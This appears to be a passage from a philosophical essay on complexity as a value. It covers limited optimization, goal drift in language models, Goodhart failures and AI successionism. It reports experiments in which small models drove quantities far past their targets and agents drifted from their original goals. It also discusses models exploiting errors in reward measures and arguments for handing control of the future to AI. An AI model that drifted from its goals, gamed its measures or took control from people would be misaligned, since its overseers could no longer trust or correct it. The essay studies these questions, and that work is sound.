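An agent that aims for a target range gains nothing by checking further once the expected total is within that range, so it avoids the counting problem. It also still avoids extremes in some situations where a satisficer wouldn't. Even if it starts with a goal of "at least 60", the algorithm may narrow the range as it proceeds, so later steps also have an upper limit.

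The weakness is that an expected total can average over very different outcomes. In the example, the agent produces a complexity of either 80 or 40, never one between 55 and 65. A 60 percent chance of 100 and a 40 percent chance of an empty world also have an expected complexity of 60. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing candidates in a way that reduces this variation. They also suggest avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, and staying close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people. They advise against minimizing any of these risks, since that would itself be extreme optimization.

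The guarantee holds in finite environments that never return to an earlier state and that the agent models correctly. It covers only the quantities that the user lists. If the user lists only complexity, an archive and a living world that both score 60 are equally acceptable.

### Whether language models stay in range

A language model has no explicit value function, so it might understand "enough" as people do. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple games ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step, it received the full history and a separate reward for each objective.

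| Game | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One two-sided target | Keep a drifting quantity near its target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two two-sided targets | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both sometimes drove one far too high |
| Diminishing returns | Divide ten units a step between two goals | Both tended to favour one goal and neglect the other |

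In the third game, each quantity had a target of 100. A model gained a point for every unit it added, but lost 10 points for every unit of deviation once a quantity was more than 10 units off. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps, then continued adding to the second until it was more than 220 units over its target. In another, it added increasing amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step near the end. By then the second quantity was almost 11,000 units over its target, so the model gained 325 points in that step and lost about 110,000.

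The fourth game began with totals of 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from the 11th step onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last ten units earned about 0.9 points, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. An explicit hint about balance improved results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization. The comparison fits the behaviour, but a maximizer of the stated rewards would have stopped, because the excess lost far more reward than it gained. The models may instead have been continuing a pattern. Adding 15, then 20, then 25 looks like a number sequence, and in the sustainability game GPT-4o mini repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider this explanation, and they don't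 claim to know the mechanism. They chose these runs to illustrate types of failure and gave no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout.

Related experiments suggest that stronger models keep to their goals better, but can still drift. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests in which agents worked on an intermediate goal and then had to return to their original one. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer periods on the intermediate goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to its original goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models resisted drift under standard pressure, but many drifted when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. Neither set of tests required models to keep several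 quantities in range, so they don't show how newer models would do at the *BioBlue* games.

### Many values instead of one

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that real intelligence doesn't work by maximizing one thing. Evolution has given animals many partly independent mechanisms for judging what is good for them, such as pain, hunger, fear and a dislike of bitter tastes. When one mechanism pushes an animal toward an extreme solution, others usually counteract it. Heylighen also draws on the earlier cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits.

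Heylighen thinks that language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would therefore not suggest using human bodies, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step. He also argues that a strict maximizer could never compare all the ways of reaching its goal, because even chess has about 30⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves.

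That last argument seems weak, because an agent can do great damage without finding the best plan. It could cover a desert in mining hardware without comparing every alternative. *BioBlue* also provides slight evidence against the claim about language models, since both models it tested had learned from human writing and still pursued one objective at the expense of the other. The evidence is only slight because abstract numbers give a model much less context than a proposal to kill people does.

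The claim that competing values make extremes less likely is more plausible. In a discussion of a version of this claim for satisficers, Armstrong noted that an agent with two targets is equivalent to an agent with one, because we can define its value as the smaller of its two margins of success. One of his readers answered that each added target makes it harder for the agent to meet all its targets while ruining something else, since the targets are often connected to things that aren't targets. For example, it is difficult to give people good health, friendship and music while making them miserable.

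This is encouraging for a theory that combines complexity with other goods, but the other goods provide the restraint. Evolution also selected its mixture of values for survival and reproduction, which doesn't show that the mixture is good, since tapeworms survive and reproduce well too.

### When optimizing an incomplete measure does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled an agent that divides limited resources among several things people value but optimizes a measure that includes only some of them. They found that, under certain conditions, continued optimization makes the overall result arbitrarily bad, because the agent takes resources away from whatever the measure omits.

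Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 units of land, of which *c* support complexity and *h* support happiness. True value is log₁₀ c + log₁₀ h, but the agent's measure counts only *c*. Most of the land is unused at first.

| c | h | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Optimization helps while the agent uses empty land and does harm once it starts taking land used for happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can get better results by updating the measure as they go, which requires them to notice what it leaves out.

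Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied measures with random errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers often penalize a model for straying from its original behaviour, to try to keep it from exploiting errors. The paper shows that this penalty may not be enough if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, because the model can then get an arbitrarily high score while doing no more good than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization can still achieve real improvements.

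The penalty they studied limits the average change in behaviour, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred changes behaviour by only about 0.12 bits of KL divergence, so a mild penalty may allow it. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent could raise that probability to at most one in 10,000.

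A more recent example concerns programs that automatically improve the instructions and code around a language model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that with enough searching, such a program can raise the score on a fixed set of tasks while leaving performance on other tasks unchanged or worse. GEPA, one such program, showed strong early gains but poor transfer when new tasks were added after a first round of optimization.

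*Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized, which tend to appear as optimization gets stronger. The mildest is that high scorers are partly lucky. If true value and error follow independent bell curves with the same spread, error makes up, on average, half of a high scorer's lead over the mean. The other three are that raising the score may not raise the value, that the relationship between score and value may break down at extremes, and that other agents may manipulate the measure. Limited optimization is most useful against the later failures and can't remove the first.

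In the land example, a target of 90 for complexity stops the agent before it takes any land used for happiness. This prevents the collapse, but true value is 2.95, while an even split of the land would give 3.40. Lowering the target to 50 reduces true value to 2.70, because the agent then leaves 40 units of land unused. To do better, someone would have to tell the agent that happiness matters too.

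## Theories that combine complexity with several other goods

Some theories include these repairs from the start. They treat complexity as one good among several, so it is less of a problem for them that noise or an unread archive can be complex. They still have to explain how the goods combine and which world is best as a result.

### Diverse material bound into one

Robert Nozick's account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) is the closest of these to a theory of value based purely on complexity. He proposed that a thing has intrinsic value to the degree that it is an organic unity, meaning diverse material bound into a whole. (Moore had used the term for a whole whose value differs from the summed value of its parts.) A thing's value increases with either the diversity of its material or the tightness of its unity, if the other stays the same. A painting unifies many shapes and colours,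 and a physical theory unifies many phenomena. The account also fits the common ranking of people above animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks.

These two comparisons don't settle how much diversity makes up for a loss of unity. Suppose we count the kinds of people and activities in a place and multiply that number by the place's unity, scored from 0 to 1. An easygoing town with 50 kinds and a unity of 0.4 scores 20. A prison camp with 30 kinds scores 27 if its unity is 0.9, since everything in it serves one purpose. If we favour diversity by squaring the number of kinds, the town scores 1,000 and the camp 810. But a camp with 60 kinds and the same unity would be both more diverse and more unified than the town, so it would score higher whatever the weights.

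One could answer that the camp isn't unified, because the prisoners and the guards want different things. That seems right, but it implies that the camp improves once the guards break the prisoners so thoroughly that they share the guards' aims.

Complexity is clearly essential to this theory, since value just is a certain kind of complexity. The drawback is that the best world is whatever binds the most diverse material most tightly, and this could be an enormous cross-referenced encyclopedia that nobody reads.

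### Contrast and harmony in experience

Whitehead located value in experience. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), he described beauty as the way the parts of an experience adapt to one another. In its lesser form, the parts merely don't clash, as in a quiet, uneventful afternoon. In its greater form, they also contrast, and the contrasts make the whole more intense, as when a dissonant chord makes the next one more satisfying. He thought an imperfect attempt at the greater form could be worth more than a perfect example of the lesser, and that even perfection becomes tedious if it repeats forever.

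On this theory, the best world keeps changing and is full of vivid experiences whose parts differ sharply but still fit together. A flat, contented world therefore can't be the best, and neither can one that repeats endlessly. The theory rules out the unread archive less clearly, because in Whitehead's metaphysics even the archive's electrons have experiences. To rule it out, a follower of the theory would have to say that these experiences are too faint to matter.

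Whitehead could also account for suffering, which he understood as discord, where parts of an experience destroy one another. Much pain fits this description, as when a toothache ruins a conversation. But for the prisoner whose captors combine dread, guilt and false hope, the parts of the experience reinforce each other. His guilt deepens the dread, and each disappointed hope gives the guilt a new meaning. It is hard to call this discord except on the grounds that it is agonizing, and then we are denying the experience value because agony is bad rather than because its parts lack harmony.

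### Richness in nature

In *Value as Richness* (1982), Peter Miller argued that theories of value based on psychology can't explain why nature has worth beyond its usefulness to people. He wanted a theory that didn't start from experience, so he proposed richness as a value that a forest and a human life could both have. Gregory Mikkelson later developed the idea into a theory of environmental value that combines diversity with unity, much as Nozick did. He applied this theory to living things, species and ecosystems.

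Suppose an island has deer but no wolves. The deer eat most of the young trees, and the plants that depend on shade disappear. Bringing in wolves would frighten the deer and kill some of them, but more kinds of plants and birds could then live there, with more connections among them. Richness is therefore a reason to bring in wolves. The theory's best world is probably something like Earth before industry, or an even more intricate biosphere if someone could design one.

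This matches what many conservationists want, and it doesn't require claiming that ferns have feelings. But richness can't be all that matters in the case of the deer. If we could make their deaths painless and leave everything else on the island the same, that would surely make the island better without making it any richer.

### "Net positive" and "functional"

Two recent theories define value in terms of information and then qualify the definition. Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, tells moral agents to preserve and enhance "net positive" deep information. He thinks every measure of complexity is flawed, including the logical depth that Vidal and Delahaye rely on, so he identifies complex systems by their characteristics. Such systems have many interacting parts without central control, need a flow of energy, organize themselves, and behave in ways that nobody would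 predict from the parts. He adds that most experts also require them to adapt.

By these criteria, rainforests, societies and the world economy are complex, while novels, symphonies and microchips are not. Solis thinks an alien looking at a Nobel winner's novel would see only paper with ink on it. He concludes that such things have only instrumental value, which comes from what they mean to people.

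The Bitcoin ledger does nothing by itself, so it would have no value of its own either. But the network of machines that produces the ledger has no central control, uses a great deal of energy, and adjusts the difficulty of mining as machines join and leave. Since Solis counts the global Internet as an adaptive complex system, it isn't clear how he could exclude this network.

Solis thinks complex systems have intrinsic value mainly because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. This shows that complex systems are necessary for ethics, as they are for cruelty, but something can be necessary and still valuable only as a means, like oxygen. Solis considers a similar case, the sun, and says that we have no duties towards it because we can't affect it. That explains the lack of duties, but not why being a prerequisite makes anything good in itself.

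The qualifier "net positive" excludes complex systems that harm others intentionally or needlessly, as well as simpler ones that substantially harm more complex ones. Solis's examples of the second kind include mosquitoes, smallpox and the plague bacterium. He admits that no foreseeable technology could recreate them, but thinks the misery they cause outweighs this. Misery is a matter of how experience feels, so the qualifier brings valence into the theory but leaves its weight unspecified.

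Keas and Gould (2026), in *Life's Complex Specified Information Is a Kind of Value*, rely on function instead. They focus on improbable arrangements that also meet an independent requirement, which gives them a function. A gene meets the requirements for making a working protein, and an aeroplane meets those for flying. Keas and Gould argue that information of this sort, when it supports or comes from life, is a fourth kind of value alongside the epistemic, the moral and the aesthetic. All four involve a standard of correctness, come in degrees, and are rare among the possibilities. For example, there are far more ways to be dead than alive, and far more ways to write a bad story than a good one.

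Rarity is weak evidence of value, as one of their own illustrations, the royal flush, shows. A poker player is dealt a royal flush about once in 650,000 hands. The worst hand in ordinary poker, 7-5-4-3-2 in mixed suits, comes up about once in 2,550 hands, which makes it rarer than a full house, at about once in 694. The royal flush and the worst hand are both rare, but the rules of poker make only the royal flush valuable.

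Keas and Gould put more weight on correctness. A heart that can't pump blood is defective, whatever anyone thinks of it, and they hold that living things are valuable at least partly because they contain standards like this. But a smallpox virus also has parts that can work properly or fail, and we want them to fail, so a part can work as it should without this being good. Keas and Gould also use biological function to help explain the moral rule against gluttony, since overeating damages the body. But a vasectomy also stops a healthy organ from doing its job, and many people see nothing bad in that if the man wanted it and feels fine. The illnesses overeating causes are bad for the person who has them, and this seems to explain the rule better than function does.

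### Joy, growth and the worthy successor

In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel names joy, growth and choice as his basic values. Complexity is part of growth, which for him involves creating new patterns. His best world would contain minds that enjoy their lives, keep growing, and decide for themselves how to grow.

He doesn't say how to weigh the three goods against each other, and they can conflict. Suppose a village is happy and wants to stay exactly as it is. If every change has to respect people's choices, the village can stay, but if choice is only one of three goods to be weighed, enough growth and joy elsewhere could justify taking its land.

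Daniel Faggella defines a worthy successor to humanity as an intelligence so capable and valuable that we ought to prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. He thinks *potentia* should grow, by which he means roughly all the powers that living things use to persist and expand what they can do. But he also requires the successor to be conscious and autopoietic, meaning that it maintains itself and keeps generating new powers and forms. Robert Wright questioned him about sentience and the traits of a worthy successor in a January interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026).

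An AI that lacks either consciousness or autopoiesis isn't worthy, however powerful it is. Among AIs that have both, more potentia is better, so the best world contains a conscious intelligence whose powers never stop growing. The two requirements don't by themselves guarantee that this intelligence enjoys its existence, or that there is more than one of it. A solitary mind that expanded through the galaxies in permanent anguish would meet both requirements, though Faggella may expect a greater mind to have better experiences.

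Potentia is also hard to define. Shapiro once shared the belief in the title of his *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), but he can only guess that potentia means "the spark of life". One critic of Faggella argues that this vagueness protects the idea. Complexity and entropy have definitions, so anyone can work out that their maximum is noise or a cloud of gas. The critic thinks a definition of potentia would probably reveal an equally silly maximum.

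A defender, who doesn't claim to speak for Faggella, replies that potentia is life becoming more complex in a way that respects people's individuality, not a quantity to maximize. For the defender, the real question is what kind of process we want to shape the future. This reading avoids the silly result of maximizing potentia by adding respect for individuals, a moral requirement that growing capacity doesn't include.

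### Taking away one value at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested a way to find out how much each value in a set contributes. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined a powerful agent that has nearly all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Without concern for consciousness, it might go on making discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

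We can do the same to the theories above.

| Theory | Value removed | A world that then does very well |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | unity | a warehouse with one of everything |
| Nozick | diversity | a flawless crystal |
| Whitehead | contrast | faint, untroubled calm |
| Whitehead | harmony | violent clashes of feeling, including agony |
| Goertzel | joy | minds that choose to grow and get no pleasure from it |
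| Goertzel | growth | contented people who choose to live the same day forever |
| Goertzel | choice | happy, growing people whom someone else manages like a garden |
| Faggella | consciousness | ever more capable machines with nobody inside |
| Faggella | autopoiesis and growing capacity | one aware mind that never changes |

Every item on these theories' lists matters, which counts in their favour. But the test can remove only what is already on a list, so it can't show that anything is missing. It didn't reveal that Nozick leaves out suffering or that Faggella leaves out company. The agent also optimizes as hard as it can, which makes the results this extreme. A person who lost the capacity for boredom would probably just watch the same film many times.

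Complexity itself does worse on the test. *Complexity of value* reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, and "adventure and novelty", but not complexity. The nearest items are harmony and proportion, in the things people contemplate and in their own lives. So an agent could have every value Frankena listed without caring about complexity as such, and it's hard to say what would be wrong with the world it made. That world would still contain plenty of complexity, since friendship and knowledge can't be very simple.

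### Complex values and simple worlds

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and ethics, however, warned in 2010 against assuming that complex values lead to complex outcomes. Someone may value many things, and the best outcome by their own values may still be a universe filled mostly with one of them.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a theory recognizes 21 goods. Twenty of them, such as knowledge and friendship, have diminishing returns, so that *x* units of resources spent on any one of them produce a value of

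100 × ln(1 + x)

The 21st is a simple pleasure that yields 1 point per unit no matter how much there already is. It makes sense to put resources into each of the twenty until the next unit would add less than 1 point. That happens at 99 units each, or 1,980 in all, and everything beyond that goes to the simple pleasure.

| Resources available | Spent on the twenty goods | Spent on the simple pleasure |
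|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A person with these values would live a varied life with few resources and never suspect what the values imply when resources are plentiful. Adding more goods to a theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the best world will be varied. As resources grow, the good whose returns diminish most slowly will eventually dominate, and including more goods only delays this.

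Conversely, simple goals can have intricate results. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, and it has produced orchids and octopuses. A program trained only to win at Go becomes very elaborate as it learns.

In one technical sense, though, a simple theory does have a simple best world. Suppose a short program can list every possible world and another can calculate each world's value. Together they can find the best world by checking them all and printing the winner. So, for some fixed constant *c*,

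K(best world) ≤ K(list of worlds) + K(value function) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program, as before. Checking every world would take absurdly long, but K ignores running time. A theory that someone can state briefly and a computer can apply therefore always has a best world with a short description, or at least one such world if several tie. (Noise escapes the argument because no program can calculate K itself.)

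If an agent applies a brief formula for value, the world that maximizes it can't be rich in the sense of needing a long description. That kind of richness has to come from a long list of values, from chance, or from the many inhabitants making their own decisions. A world with a short description needn't be dull, though. The digits of π have a short description, and so might a world whose simple laws produced a long history of life.

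An agent that wanted to fill the universe with a single pleasure would need starships, fusion reactors and defences, which are complicated. But it would want them only as tools, and would do without them if it could produce the pleasure directly.

### Formal conditions and substantive ones

These theories all face the same dilemma. The condition they add to complexity can be formal, such as unity, diversity, rarity or self-maintenance, which we can check without knowing what is good. But then something bad or empty can meet it, as the prison camp, the worst poker hand and the smallpox virus did. Or the condition can be substantive, such as joy, freedom from misery or respect for individuals. That excludes the bad cases, but mainly because choosing it already assumes a view of what is good, and complexity may add nothing.

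Defenders can rightly say that every axiology rests on some basic judgements. Hedonists don't derive the goodness of pleasure from anything else, so it seems unfair to demand that complexity theorists do without such judgements. The objection, however, is that complexity theorists rely on the wrong ones. A hedonist's basic judgement is about pleasure, which is what hedonism says is good. But when Solis condemns smallpox because of the misery it causes, his judgement is about misery, and someone who had never thought complexity valuable would agree with him.

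A better reply is that complexity might explain why the things on Frankena's list belong there. Knowledge unifies many facts, love ties together many parts of two lives, and a good piece of music holds contrasting passages together. If Nozick is right that they all have organic unity, he has identified a shared feature that the list leaves out. But grudges and conspiracies can also bind a great deal of material together, so the theory would need to explain why unity makes love good but not a lifelong grudge.

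Complexity could also make some goods better than others without making anything good by itself. Two friendships might be equally pleasant and loyal, but in one the friends only ever play chess, while in the other they have also raised children next door to each other, quarrelled over politics and nursed each other through illness. Many people would call the second friendship better, and it's at least plausible that the variety it holds together is the reason. On this view, complexity has no value on its own but adds value when other goods are present, so the dilemma doesn't refute it.

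If complexity really ranks the goods, rather than just describing a ranking we already had, it should sometimes lead us to change that ranking. Suppose a careful comparison found more unified variety in a friendship we had thought shallow than in one we had thought deep. If we always responded to such findings by concluding that we had measured the variety wrongly, complexity would only be describing our prior opinions. None of the theories here has had a clear test of this sort, partly because none of them comes with a usable measure.

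The most modest reply is to give up the single measure. A pluralist can hold that joy, knowledge, fairness and complexity are all good, that none reduces to the others, and that no formula settles every conflict between them. Such a theory might have no single best world, and so no maximum that could turn out to be bad. But it also gives less guidance in hard cases. Complexity is easy to add to a long list of goods, but a pluralist still has to argue that it belongs there. *Complexity of value* notes that the number of things people value doesn't determine how many of them matter morally, and that the ones that do might form a small, manageable set.

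### What these theories imply about replacing humans

Faggella's theory is about who should come after humanity, and the other theories also have implications for that question. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from Vox that says AI successionists think artificial intelligence is our rightful heir and that we should hand over the world to it, even if we go extinct. This definition combines the claim that AIs should make the important decisions with the claim that a world with AIs and no people or animals could be better than one that still has them. Theories about complexity are mainly relevant to the second claim.

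If value consists of organic unity, intense experience or growing powers, a mind with more of the valued quality can replace us without loss, because nothing in the definition mentions humans. Solis's theory has a more uncomfortable implication. He allows for AIs that deserve moral consideration, and he says that a simpler system loses its claim to protection if it does substantial harm to a more complex one. Humans would be simpler than a sufficiently advanced AI, so if we harmed it badly enough, we would seem to lose our claim to protection, as mosquitoes do. Solis doesn't draw this conclusion, and he wants existing complex systems preserved, but his theory still protects us only if we do little harm to more complex systems.

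Among these goods, choice, which Goertzel values alongside joy and growth, is the best safeguard, provided that his theory requires a minimum of it that the other goods can't override. People could then veto their own replacement, however much joy and growth their successors might have.

Critics often object that successionists mistake a summary of what we value for the thing itself. In one parable, a visitor offers a man who loves a forest greener plants made of plastic and drones that sing better than birds. The visitor can supply more of any quality the man names. The critic argues that people can't list everything they love about forests, let alone about love or happiness, so an agent that increased the listed qualities might destroy the rest.

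One reader of the parable answered that a better forest obviously wouldn't be plastic, and might have redwood-sized trees with gardens of soil in their branches, glowing mushrooms, and no ticks. The reader would gladly exchange many of today's logged and depleted forests for it, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too. The same reasoning suggests making new kinds of minds while keeping the old kind.

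Variety supports that conclusion only up to a point. Under Leinster and Cobbold's measures, the most diverse mix of 100 completely different kinds of mind gives each kind 1 percent. If humans were one of the 100, that would be an argument against our extinction, but not for our staying in the majority or in charge. If two very different kinds of AI both resembled us because they learned from human writing, humans would be like the culture that resembled both of its neighbours, and the most diverse mix could leave us out altogether. Under Nehring and Puppe's measure, keeping humans would never reduce variety, so even the argument from variety depends on which measure we choose.

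The critic who told the parable argues instead that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humans are the best possible use of matter. This would make complexity irrelevant to the question. The weakness of this defence is that the founders of AI companies could also use it to pursue their own goals without justifying them, and so could AIs, if they have goals.

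Much of the argument in 2026 has been about control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting someone at a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports this, but Williams doubts his denial. People who expect a handover don't necessarily agree with Faggella, since reasoning like that of the man Teslo met doesn't depend on complexity being good.

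Torres points out that many people who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. But under the theories in this section, a mind that began as a program would be worth as much as an equally complex and joyful mind that began as a human, unless descent from humans is itself one of the goods.

Faggella has invited guests with different answers onto his podcast, The Trajectory. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a whole civilization as the successor, which leaves open who would belong to it. Forethought describes a possible deal in which present values would govern the region of space around us and distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. A maximizer would lose almost nothing by leaving the Milky Way to humans, since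 so many other galaxies are within reach. Someone who values variety might not consider it a loss.
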